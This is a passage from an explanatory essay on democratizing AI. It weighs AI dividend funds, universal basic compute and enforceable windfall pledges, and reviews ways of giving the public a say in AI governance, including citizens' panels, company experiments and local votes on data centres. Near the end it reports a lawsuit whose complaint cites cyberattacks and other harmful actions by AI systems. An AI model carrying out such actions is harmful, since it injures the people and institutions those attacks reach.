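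Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a much larger scheme on 18 June, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of large AI companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that the tax would apply to companies engaged in AI with at least $200 million in annual receipts, and that if a company also has other businesses, only its AI business would be taxed. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, which implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion altogether.

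The table compares the dividends that each fund would pay if it distributed 5% of its value a year, as Sanders proposes, in equal shares to 340 million people.

| Stake | Value | Paid out each year | Per person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | About $6 |
| 5% of all the businesses in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | About $100 |
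| 50% of the same businesses | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,030 |

OpenAI's stake alone would pay each American about $6 a year. The stake could become worth much more if OpenAI grows as its investors hope, but a tenfold rise would bring the annual dividend to only about $63.

These figures also depend on the fund being able to turn shares into cash. A young company that spends everything it earns on data centres pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to pay citizens. The fund would shrink unless the remaining shares rose in value by about as much. Selling $350 billion of AI shares every year might also lower their price.

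The two plans differ in more than size, because Sanders's bill proposes sharing governance as well as profits. Its fund would hold voting shares, and a seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

The government could also put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* relays a report that senior officials had discussed this alongside a sovereign wealth fund. Each child would own their shares, which would make it harder for a later government to take them back. But a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI would get nothing unless they had children who shared the money with them.

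### Universal basic compute

In May 2024, on the All-In podcast, Altman wondered whether people might receive compute instead of cash. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell, or donate to something like cancer research. Altman gave no detailed rules, and the proposal's effects would depend almost entirely on what those rules were.

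An example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a company with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100s, gave a tenth of it to 340 million Americans. Each person would own a two-thousandth of a chip, or a little over four hours of one H100 a year. They would have several options:

- **Use it.** By the rule of thumb for inference, it would pay for about 50 answers a day, each of 1,000 tokens, from a model with 175 billion parameters. Real systems would manage fewer.
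- **Sell it.** At $3 an hour, it would fetch about $13 a year.
- **Donate it.** If 2,000 people gave their slices to the same laboratory, it could run one H100 all year.
- **Train with it.** It would be just enough to fine-tune a small model once a year.

Which of these the scheme allows determines what it democratizes.

| Rule | Meaning | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Holders may sell their slice | Sharing profits | A few buyers collect the compute |
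| Holders may only run approved models | Widening use | The provider decides what people can do with their slice |
| Holders may train models | Widening development | Proliferation, if people pool enough slices |

Frazier's Token Floor, the monthly allowance of AI tokens for every American, is close to the second version. A donation can democratize either use or development, depending on what the recipient is allowed to do with it. None of the versions democratizes governance, because receiving compute doesn't give people a vote on what the company builds.

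The version that allows sales can return control of the compute to companies. One person's four hours are of little use for training, but a company that already has chips can combine them with millions of others. In the example, a training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take the yearly slices of about 79 million people, which a buyer could get for around $1 billion. Poorer people would have the most reason to sell, since $13 today may matter more to them than a chatbot. The buyer might be the company that gave the compute away. If everyone sold their slice back to it, the scheme would amount to a small cash payment.

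When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, the government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and a small number of investors ended up with much of the industry.

The organisers could limit the damage from sales by handing out new slices of compute every year and letting people sell only the current one. A seller would then lose at most a year's compute. The organisers could also cap how much any buyer may hold and vet anyone who wants enough for a large training run. But a cap would lower the price, because the largest companies would probably pay the most. A complete ban on sales would keep the compute spread out, but people who don't want to use it would get nothing.

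Altman's emphasis has since moved towards ownership, although he had already proposed a levy payable in shares in a 2021 essay. He had helped to fund a study that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. By 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), he was arguing that a financial stake in OpenAI is the best way to share AI's gains with the public. Recipients would carry more risk with a stake, which could make them rich or become worthless, than with a fixed monthly payment, which is worth the same however well OpenAI does.

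### Whether the promises bind

None of these schemes obliges anyone to pay. The Windfall Clause is a model contract, OpenAI describes its April ideas as exploratory, and universal basic compute has no drafted text.

A company can remove a limit it adopted voluntarily, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent for their clause. OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in the company instead.

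The OpenAI Foundation's holdings, including rights to further shares, were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants came to about 0.025% of the holdings. The foundation can't easily spend shares in an unlisted company, and it may give far more later. But a proposal to put shares in a fund for the public needs a rule for how much the fund must pay out, and when.

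A contract with an outside body that distributes the money would bind a company more firmly than a promise the company can revise alone. But the contract could be hard to enforce, because a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, with the best lawyers and perhaps the best AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor an ownership stake, payment of its legal fees and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These are sensible precautions, though the last would depend on the company giving its legal opponent access to its best model.

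Legislation is the more reliable route because a state can collect money that a company would prefer to keep. But the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. A later government can also change the terms. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Alaska's fund, which OpenAI wants to copy, can't guarantee its dividend, so a proposed AI fund would be an unreliable basis for retirement plans.

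### Would shareholders vote to slow down?

People who receive money from AI companies have a reason to want those companies to grow. Sharing profits with the public could therefore make the public less willing to support safety rules that delay a model or forbid a profitable use of it.

The larger the dividend, the more people may lose from a safety law, and the stronger their reason to oppose it. Suppose a safety law permanently cut the value of AI companies by 30%. With only the 5% stake in OpenAI, each American would lose about $2 a year, too little to change many votes. Under Sanders's plan, each would lose about $310, and a family of four would lose more than $1,200.

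A financial stake in AI could influence governments before it influences voters. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. NBC Palm Springs reported that the White House recently asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. If the government held the stake, officials considering such a request would know that it might reduce the value of the government's shares.

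Some critics suspect this is the point of the offer. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions theories that Altman wants to befriend the president or secure government contracts. Nobody outside the company can settle what its motives are, but the conflict of interest would exist even if the offer were sincere.

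There are good replies to the worry, and the simplest is that the government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%, so the Treasury gains more from a profitable AI company through taxes than it would as a 5% shareholder. Many voters also own AI shares through their pensions. But the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of equities, according to Gardels, so a public fund would extend the interest to people who have little of it now. A yearly payment labelled "AI dividend" would also be much more noticeable than tax revenue.

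Another reply is that owners can also slow AI down. Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow it down", and his commission would have the votes to try. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) make a broader case for public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends". Voting shares would protect the public better than non-voting ones. But the commission would also be responsible for a fund that pays every voter $1,000 a year, and it would be under pressure to keep the payments rising. I would rather give the power to stop a dangerous model to a regulator that doesn't own shares.

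The fund's holdings matter too. A fund that held only AI companies would gain from anything that raised their profits, even if it harmed others. If the fund held shares across the whole economy, a cyberattack that cost hospitals and banks $100 billion would also reduce its dividend. OpenAI's version, which includes businesses that use AI, is better than Sanders's in this respect. A fund could go further by accepting AI shares, then gradually selling them to buy a broad mix of investments from around the world. Citizens would still receive the original gift, but their dividend would depend much less on how fast AI grew afterwards.

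### Depending on the companies that pay

The more people depend on AI dividends, the more they lose if AI companies fail. Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts, and asks why OpenAI didn't propose expanding unemployment insurance or a basic income instead. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the fund is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage AI will do.

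A fund that owns half of the companies' stock bears half of any loss in the stock's value. If the shares lost 50%, the $1,030 dividend would fall to about $515, perhaps in the same year that a recession put many recipients out of work. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

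Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the funds of Norway and Alaska. One difference is that oil stays under the seabed until someone pumps it out, whereas a rival can overtake an AI company in a few months. If a state owned 5% of the leading company of 2026, the profits of 2030 might go to a company that didn't exist when the state made the deal. Altman's yearly levy handles this better than a one-time transfer, because it would keep adding new companies as they grew.

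A fund can also smooth its payments. Alaska now bases the amount it withdraws on the fund's average value over five years. With that method, if a fund held steady for four years and then lost half its value, the average would fall by only 10%. That gives people time to adjust, though payments would eventually fall by half if the fund never recovered. Diversification would also help, for the same reason that it weakens the conflict of interest.

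Even if its payments are smoothed, a dividend can leave a government politically dependent on the company that funds it. A company that provides a large part of the population's income can warn that a new tax or safety rule would endanger the dividend, and voters may believe it. Ordinary taxes on many industries leave a government less exposed to one company's threats. For people who lose their jobs to AI, an insurance scheme with a guaranteed benefit would be safer than a dividend, and AI taxes could pay for part of it.

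### Countries outside the fund

A national fund in the United States would pay dividends from OpenAI only to American citizens, although most of the company's users live elsewhere and people all over the world wrote the text that its models learned from. Sanders bases the public's claim on "the collective knowledge of humanity", an argument that also applies to people in other countries.

People in poorer countries may have the most to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could stop these countries from growing richer through industries that rely on cheap labour, as poor countries often have. Those countries would then need help just as their workers became less competitive, and they couldn't tax a company based in California as easily as the United States could.

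Some foreign governments have bought stakes in AI companies. The state funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, and those of Qatar and Abu Dhabi have invested in xAI, according to Brandsit's *Government funds are investing more and more heavily in AI*. Britain started a £500 million fund in 2026 for its own AI companies. This approach works for countries that already have money. Malawi doesn't have a billion dollars to spare for a funding round, and a fund of its own would have few local AI companies to invest in.

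The Windfall Clause deals with this better than any national scheme because its money is meant for the whole world. Spending it where people are poorest would also do more good per dollar. The objection is that a private contract would let unelected people decide who gets hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes passed by a legislature are often more legitimate, and suggest the public could elect some of the people who distribute the windfall. They also say a well-designed global tax should replace the clause if one ever becomes possible.

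As a compromise, a national fund could reserve part of its money for people abroad. If Sanders's fund gave 10% of its yearly payments to the world's poorest billion people, each of them would receive $35, and each American's dividend would fall from about $1,030 to about $925. Congress might well refuse, since people abroad don't vote in American elections.

OpenAI is funding some work on the problem through an August grant to the Windfall Trust, which will run working groups on AI and economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, plus an international group on coordination between countries. There is no regional group for Africa or Asia, home to most of the people an American fund would not cover.

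## Judging proposals to give the public a say in AI governance

Proposals to share AI governance offer people a say in which models companies build or who may use them. An American could receive $1,000 a year from an AI fund without having any say in those decisions. The main questions about such a proposal are which decision people would influence and what would happen if the company or ministry disliked their answer.

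### Forms a say can take

Voters already have some say over AI because they elect legislators, who can pass laws that bind every company in the country, including those that would never volunteer for oversight. Seger and colleagues point out that using existing institutions avoids having to build new ones, but that AI rules can be held up by old political disputes and apply only within one country. An election also combines AI with every other issue, so someone who likes one party's hospital policy and another's AI policy has to choose between them. A referendum avoids this because people vote on a single issue.

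In a consultation, a ministry or company invites comments from anyone. This costs little to run, but the people who reply tend to have spare time or a strong interest, and the organisers can't always tell who they are. When the US communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted more than 7 million of them. Language models now make it easy to word every fake comment differently.

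A citizens' panel is harder to flood because the organisers choose the members. They invite people at random, then pick from those who accept so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Matching matters because panels are small. In a purely random draw of 18 people, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has a 15% chance of getting no seat. Members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion law and recommended changing the constitution. The government then held a referendum in May 2018, and about two-thirds of voters backed the change.

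Developers can also ask the public what rules a model should follow and train the model on the answers. This can change a product within months, without waiting for a law, but only if the developer uses the answers.

### Who keeps the final word

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks these arrangements by how much power a company or government hands over. Its "Democracy Levels" are modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table uses the paper's example of a company that needs rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people.

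| Level | What the public process does | Who writes the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company |
| 1 | Advises, when the company asks and on the question it sets | The company, after reading a panel's recommendations |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision that the company can change only by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel, unless the company amends or vetoes its rules |
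| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel, unless its rules turn out to be unworkable |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A panel that meets whenever the company is about to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Public bodies that check one another and can reopen the rules themselves |

The step from level 1 to level 2 is bigger than it may look, because at level 2 outsiders can see when a company overrules the public. The company has to do so by a procedure it announced beforehand, whereas at level 1 it can drop a recommendation without telling anyone.

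One organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its decisions on individual posts are binding, and Ovadya and colleagues place them at level 4. Its opinions on Meta's general policies are only advice, so they are at level 1. The board's members were never meant to be representative of the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI, by contrast, have roughly representative participants but no power to decide.

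A high level is therefore not always an improvement. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to participants' answer can lock in a poor decision if the participants are unrepresentative or badly informed. They suggest checking the quality of the process, whether the organisation can legally commit itself, and whether the public knows about and trusts the process. A company that isn't ready for a permanent commitment could make a decision binding for two years.

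The levels also don't measure how important a decision is. A binding vote on a chatbot's tone would be level 3, but it would give people less influence over their lives than a level 2 process about whether to release a model that can find new software flaws.

### Three experiments

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 US adults for Collective Constitutional AI. The participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, such as principles about honesty or fairness, and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the statements that had broad support and trained a research model on them.

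The public's principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting model did about as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias, so public input doesn't have to make a model worse. The measure of public opinion was fairly rough, though. Each statement received an average of 34 votes, so the support recorded for a typical statement could easily be wrong by more than ten percentage points.

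Anthropic decided what to do with the results. Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one of the principles to train a model it deployed. They place the exercise at about level 1. They say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for accepting or rejecting principles in advance, and level 3 with a binding promise to adopt the results.

For its collective alignment work, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from a range of countries to rank several possible answers to requests on sensitive subjects and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its existing Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and drafted changes where the two disagreed. It adopted some of these changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. This is also level 1, but OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements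 that the company passed over.

Meta has run its Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since late 2022. The forums are deliberative polls, in which organisers survey people, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. The 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, notes that such polls produce survey results, while smaller citizens' juries tend to write full recommendations. A company has more room to interpret survey results. For example, if 60% of participants want chatbots to be "more careful", Meta still has to decide what that means in practice.

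In all three experiments, the company chose the question, which was about how AI should behave. No company asked the public whether it should build its next model or who should get access to it. The experiments are good ways to improve a product and give developers practice. If a government wants the public to have a say over dangerous capabilities, the public would have to be asked a different question, probably by someone other than the company.

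### Does governance come before access?

Seger and colleagues argue that sharing governance takes precedence over the other three meanings of democratizing AI. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Widening use, widening development and sharing profits can each do harm as well as good.
2. Whether they are desirable therefore depends on the interests and values of the people they affect.
3. Democratic processes are the fairest way to weigh those interests and values against one another.
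4. So when such a process restricts access, the restriction has a better claim to be called democratic than the access it prevents.

Suppose a citizens' panel recommends letting only vetted laboratories use a model that designs proteins, and parliament agrees. A company that published the weights anyway would let more people build on the model, but it would also overrule the public.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Seger and colleagues want people to accept that the democratic process was fair and careful. They don't claim that such a process always finds the best answer, or that everyone will agree with it. But someone who expects the process to be unfair and careless has little reason to rank it above access.

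A more basic objection is that democracy exists mainly to protect people's freedom to live by their own values. Zuckerberg's case for personal superintelligence is close to this view. He starts from the conflict between people's values and concludes that everyone should have an AI that serves their own aims. Masley makes a similar case more carefully by contrasting two ideas of democracy. "Pluralist" democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed and stops them from overriding one another. "Homogenizing" democracy looks for the values that the good majority supposedly shares and imposes them on everyone else.

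Masley thinks voting on a chatbot's values would be homogenizing, and that many people who call for it would dislike the result. Masley expects a chatbot that matched the median American's views to be unsure about evolution, and cites a poll in which more Americans had a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, president of the slave-holding Confederacy. Masley would prefer that communities with different outlooks have their own models.

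This is a good reason not to settle facts by vote. It is less of a problem for an exercise like Anthropic's, where the questions were about general principles and the public wanted more objectivity. But a majority could choose principles that treat a minority's religion or sexuality as a danger, so a public process for writing a model's rules needs limits that the participants can't vote away.

The two sides agree about many cases. Masley would let the public control AI that could produce powerful weapons. Ovadya and colleagues say that individuals should ideally make most decisions about how they use AI. They see a stronger case for a democratic decision when a use affects third parties, when those third parties can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. A model that could help start an epidemic meets all three conditions, unlike a poem someone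 asks a chatbot to write, which meets none.

The hard cases are in between, such as an AI companion that might comfort a lonely adult but make a lonely teenager dependent on it. Individuals can't settle for themselves which decisions should be left to them, so a company, a court or a legislature has to. The precedence claim is most convincing here, because the public has more right to decide where private choice ends than a company that sells the product. But this supports precedence only within the limits that liberal democracies already put on majorities. For example, a vote could justify restricting a tool for designing pathogens, but not barring Muslims from using a chatbot.

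### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, accepts that AI needs democratic governance but opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about it. He makes five objections:

1. **It rests on weak grounds.** Power needs democratic approval when it is coercive or has pervasive effects on people's lives. Himmelreich argues that AI never has such effects by itself, because it always works within an institution, such as a benefits office, that already has the power.
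2. **It is redundant.** Legislatures, courts and regulators already cover much of what the new processes would do.
3. **It uses up resources, and unfairly.** The people whom AI harms most often have the least time and money for meetings.
4. **It is morally short-sighted.** It overlooks some moral problems and creates others. A panel on a benefits algorithm, for instance, might spend a week on the software and never discuss whether the benefit is too low.
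5. **It is the wrong remedy for injustice.** As Lin explains the point, voting treats everyone as formally equal, and a majority can use its equal votes to ignore a minority.

Himmelreich would instead make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic. That could mean, for example, requiring an agency to publish its reasons before it buys an AI system, and giving citizens a way to challenge those reasons.

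In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general. They identify eight "traps", arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, and conclude only that people shouldn't dismiss it too early or for bad reasons.

In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers two common doubts about public control of AI. The first is that democracies decide badly because voters are polarised, misinformed and inclined to ignore experts. Zimmermann accepts much of this description of voters but argues that control by corporate boards is worse, and that the remedy is to strengthen the journalists and campaigners who help the public understand what is at stake. The second doubt is that public control is impossible because a few firms already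 own the technology. Zimmermann calls this fatalism self-fulfilling, because those firms keep their power if nobody challenges it.

The claim that corporate boards are worse needs to be argued case by case. A board is probably better at choosing a chip supplier but worse at deciding how much risk strangers should bear. Zimmermann's example is more persuasive. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names such as HessenData and VeRA, with little informed debate about whether citizens want it. Existing institutions evidently didn't make public involvement redundant there. But Zimmermann's remedy, public input before officials sign such deals, is much like what Himmelreich wants from a more democratic administration, so they disagree less about procurement than their papers' titles suggest.

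### The argument from equality

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, find two gaps in existing arguments for public participation. Some arguments rest on its results, and others appeal to legitimacy but say more about how to involve people than about why. The trouble with relying on results is that if the only reason to consult people is that it makes AI more accurate or popular, then a company that could get the same results from a good survey would have no reason to give anyone a say. They argue that people deserve one anyway:

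1. Relations between people are unjust if some can set the conditions under which others act, and the others have no such power in return. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called this domination.
2. Some AI systems set such conditions. Search engines and social media influence what people learn and whom they meet, and government algorithms select people for fraud investigations.
3. So the people who live under these systems should share control over them, even if their participation doesn't improve the results.

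Wielinga and Buijsman support this with research on how people judge procedures. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants didn't think the algorithm was fairer when its workings were explained, but they did when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard. They acknowledge that participants may instead have thought it fairer because they tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was already the best.

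Either explanation supports giving people real control, because the participants could have changed the result. But a company could also cynically conclude from the experiment that if people feel better about a decision after discussing it, a discussion that can't change anything might be an easy way to get them to accept it. Survey results showing that participants were satisfied are therefore poor evidence that they had any power.

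The argument from equality directly answers Himmelreich's first objection. Social networks and search engines have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms, so it is artificial to attribute all the power to the institution and none to the AI. In some Dutch municipalities, civil servants introduced algorithms on their own authority, without an elected body choosing them. On the third objection, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. For people who are too ill or too busy to take part, they would look for another way to represent those people's interests, because asking them for unpaid expertise could itself be exploitative.

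Paying participants helps, but it can't give a single parent with two jobs the time to take part. The argument also applies much better to AI that people can't escape, such as a fraud detector that checks their claims, than to AI they can ignore, such as an image generator. Wielinga and Buijsman also accept that a fair procedure may sometimes be worth a somewhat worse result. That is reasonable for dividing up benefits, but it would be hard to accept if the worse result were a pandemic. For catastrophic risks, defenders of participation therefore still need to show that it leads to good decisions.

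### Who counts as affected

Under the all-affected principle, a popular answer to the question of who should take part, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. Lin observes that AI may affect almost everyone on Earth, which makes the principle impossible to apply literally. Sampling helps only up to a point. A world panel of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would have about 41 Americans, two or three Malawians and probably nobody who speaks a given language with 200,000 speakers.

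The all-subjected principle is narrower, because it includes only people whom a decision forces to do something. It would give a say to a claimant who must use an AI system to receive benefits, but not to someone who tries a chatbot for fun. This makes the group manageable but leaves out many victims. For example, a patient whose hospital closes after an AI-assisted cyberattack would have no say, because they were never subject to the developer's rules.

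A company's staff are another possible starting point. They have to follow its decisions every day and know more than outsiders about what it is building. But many of them own shares in it, and they don't bear most of the risks that fall on the public.

It is usually better to divide decisions about AI among different groups than to have one group decide everything. People who live near a data centre have the best claim to decide about its noise and water use. Patients and doctors have a good claim to influence how a hospital uses AI. A national legislature, or a treaty between several countries, is the natural place to decide on capabilities that could kill people anywhere. A proposal to give "the public" a say should state which people it means for each decision.

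Proportional representation can also be unfair. Wielinga and Buijsman want guaranteed representation for groups that already suffer oppression, and want decision-makers to give those groups' views due weight. If a face recognition system mostly misidentifies members of a group that makes up 3% of a city, a proportional panel of 50 would include only one or two people who know the problem from experience. Reserving more seats for the group would help, but someone would have to choose which groups qualify.

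Whoever pays for a public input process usually decides who takes part. In 2023, Anthropic consulted only Americans, although people in many countries use its models. That scope was sensible for an experiment, but it would be a poor basis for claiming worldwide consent.

### Which kind of democratizing does most against injustice?

Lin compares three of the four meanings of "democratizing AI", all except democratizing profits, as remedies for what researchers call algorithmic injustice. Lin uses the term to mean that AI adds to unfair differences in power between social groups, often without anyone intending it. The table gives examples from Lin's paper.

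| Meaning | How it can reduce injustice | How it can make injustice worse |
|---|---|---|
| Widening use | Google's screening tool for diabetic eye disease helps patients in India, where eye doctors are scarce | An algorithm that gives Black patients less care does more harm as more hospitals adopt it |
| Widening development | More women on the team might have noticed that Apple's 2014 health app couldn't track periods | Many developers build on the same few models, so the same people lose out everywhere |
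| Sharing governance | San Francisco banned police use of face recognition and required public input on surveillance technology | Industry captures the regulator, or a majority outvotes the people who bear the harm |

Lin doesn't say which meaning of "democratizing AI" is best, because each can help or entrench existing power, depending on the version. Among the forms of governance, Lin finds randomly selected panels promising, since moderators can keep confident speakers from dominating and members have time to reconsider. Lin still wants to know who sets the questions and whether anyone will act on the answers.

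The comparison suggests one advantage of governance. If a hospital algorithm is biased, a regulator can order hospitals to stop using it, whereas extra users and developers can only work around it. Zimmermann (2026), in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, likewise points out that wide access to AI doesn't give ordinary people control over how companies build it. But governance can't replace the other kinds of democratization, since a citizens' panel can't do practical work such as examining patients' eyes.

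Lin also warns of "democracy washing", in which the label "democratizing AI" discourages people from looking at what a company is doing. Seger and colleagues would deal with this by calling wider use and development of AI "broad accessibility" instead. Lin would keep "democratizing" for all the meanings, as long as speakers make clear which one they mean.

### Slow, ignorant or captured?

Public processes can be too slow for AI. In Ireland, about 18 months passed between the panel's first weekend on abortion and the referendum. Open-weight models have recently matched some closed models about four months after their release, so a panel that started work when a dangerous capability appeared might report after anyone could download a model that had it.

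The best way to reduce delays from public input is to ask the public about rules before anyone needs them. A panel could decide which test results should oblige a company to restrict a model, and engineers could then apply the rule in a day. Ovadya and colleagues add that a process inside a company can move faster than legislation. Some delay is worth accepting where a mistake would be permanent, as with releasing open weights.

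The public's lack of technical knowledge may be less of an obstacle than sceptics expect. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent several days on whether AI should be accurate or explainable when it can't be both. The jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. That distinction is sensible, and people can draw it without knowing how to train a model. The result doesn't show that a jury could judge whether a safety test is technically sound. A jury would have to rely on experts for that, so the choice of experts matters a great deal.

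An interested party can capture a process by choosing its speakers. A company can also pick a harmless question, or pay the firm that runs the panel, which might want to be hired again. Elected bodies have similar problems. Lin cites research that US policy responds more to industry and the rich than to the middle and working classes. AI companies also try to influence legislation, as OpenAI did when it lobbied against California's SB 1047. An independent organiser and a public record of who chose the speakers would make capture harder.

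Consulting the public without giving it power may be the most common failure. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply a ladder of participation that Sherry Arnstein drew up for city planning in 1969. The ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and it classes informing and consulting people, which fall in between, as tokenism. They report that AI projects usually get no higher than tokenism. Their "Right to AI" is a right to shape and govern AI systems, unlike the access that OpenAI proposed under the same name. Their version of the ladder puts people who only use a company's AI at the bottom.

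All these faults have to be compared with those of companies deciding alone. Seger and colleagues cite the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which followed cost-cutting decisions by BP, and suggest that competition could make AI developers just as rash. Developers know more about their models than any panel and can act within hours. But they profit from taking the risks they are judging, while other people may bear most of the harm.

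Companies can find it hard to share power even when they try. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the ethics board that Google set up in 2019 after two years of work. The board had nine outside members and no legal power to block anything. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, whose remarks about gay and transgender people led to protests. Three members stepped down, and within a week Google abandoned the board. Suleyman concluded that people will have to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. A representative panel would include many people whose opinions offend an AI company's staff, and the company couldn't dismiss them if the panel's decisions were binding.

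The case for letting the public decide is good when a mistake would be hard to reverse and would mostly hurt people outside the company. If a mistake would do little harm and the company could quickly correct it, advice from users is probably enough.

### Local votes on data centres

Data centres give the public an unusual chance to influence AI development, because they need land, electricity and permission, often from a local government. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data centre. In April 2026 Port Washington, Wisconsin, where developers are building another, held a referendum on whether the city should need voters' approval before it creates large tax districts to subsidise development. Such a rule is close to level 4 for one narrow decision, since every proposal for a large tax district would automatically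 start a binding vote.

Such votes give residents real power over the building. They can refuse a subsidy or protect their water supply, but they have no say over what the developer trains on the chips. After a refusal, the developer can also look for another site. Project Blue's developer carried on with a redesigned version outside Tucson's city limits. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise can therefore win locally, but if the worry is that AI might help make weapons, a local win may only move the danger elsewhere.

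Masley doubts that opponents of data centres speak for the public as much as they say. They often claim that "no one is asking for" them, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. Masley also believes that data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industries do. If that is right, it is a reason to treat them like factories, but towns hold hearings and votes about factories too. Chatbot users also have a legitimate interest in the outcome, and most of them live elsewhere. A national rule on electricity prices and water use would take account of both neighbours and users better than hundreds of separate local fights.

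### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also lists bioweapons as a hazard.

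A lawsuit lets people who hold no office demand a binding decision, and a court order could reach all five companies at once, which no town can do. But nobody elected the plaintiffs, and the judge has to decide what the law requires, whatever the public wants. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. In 2004 the state's voters limited private suits under its unfair competition law to plaintiffs who have lost money or property, so California's public has already voted on a version of the question of who counts as affected. That limit could be an obstacle for a case about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

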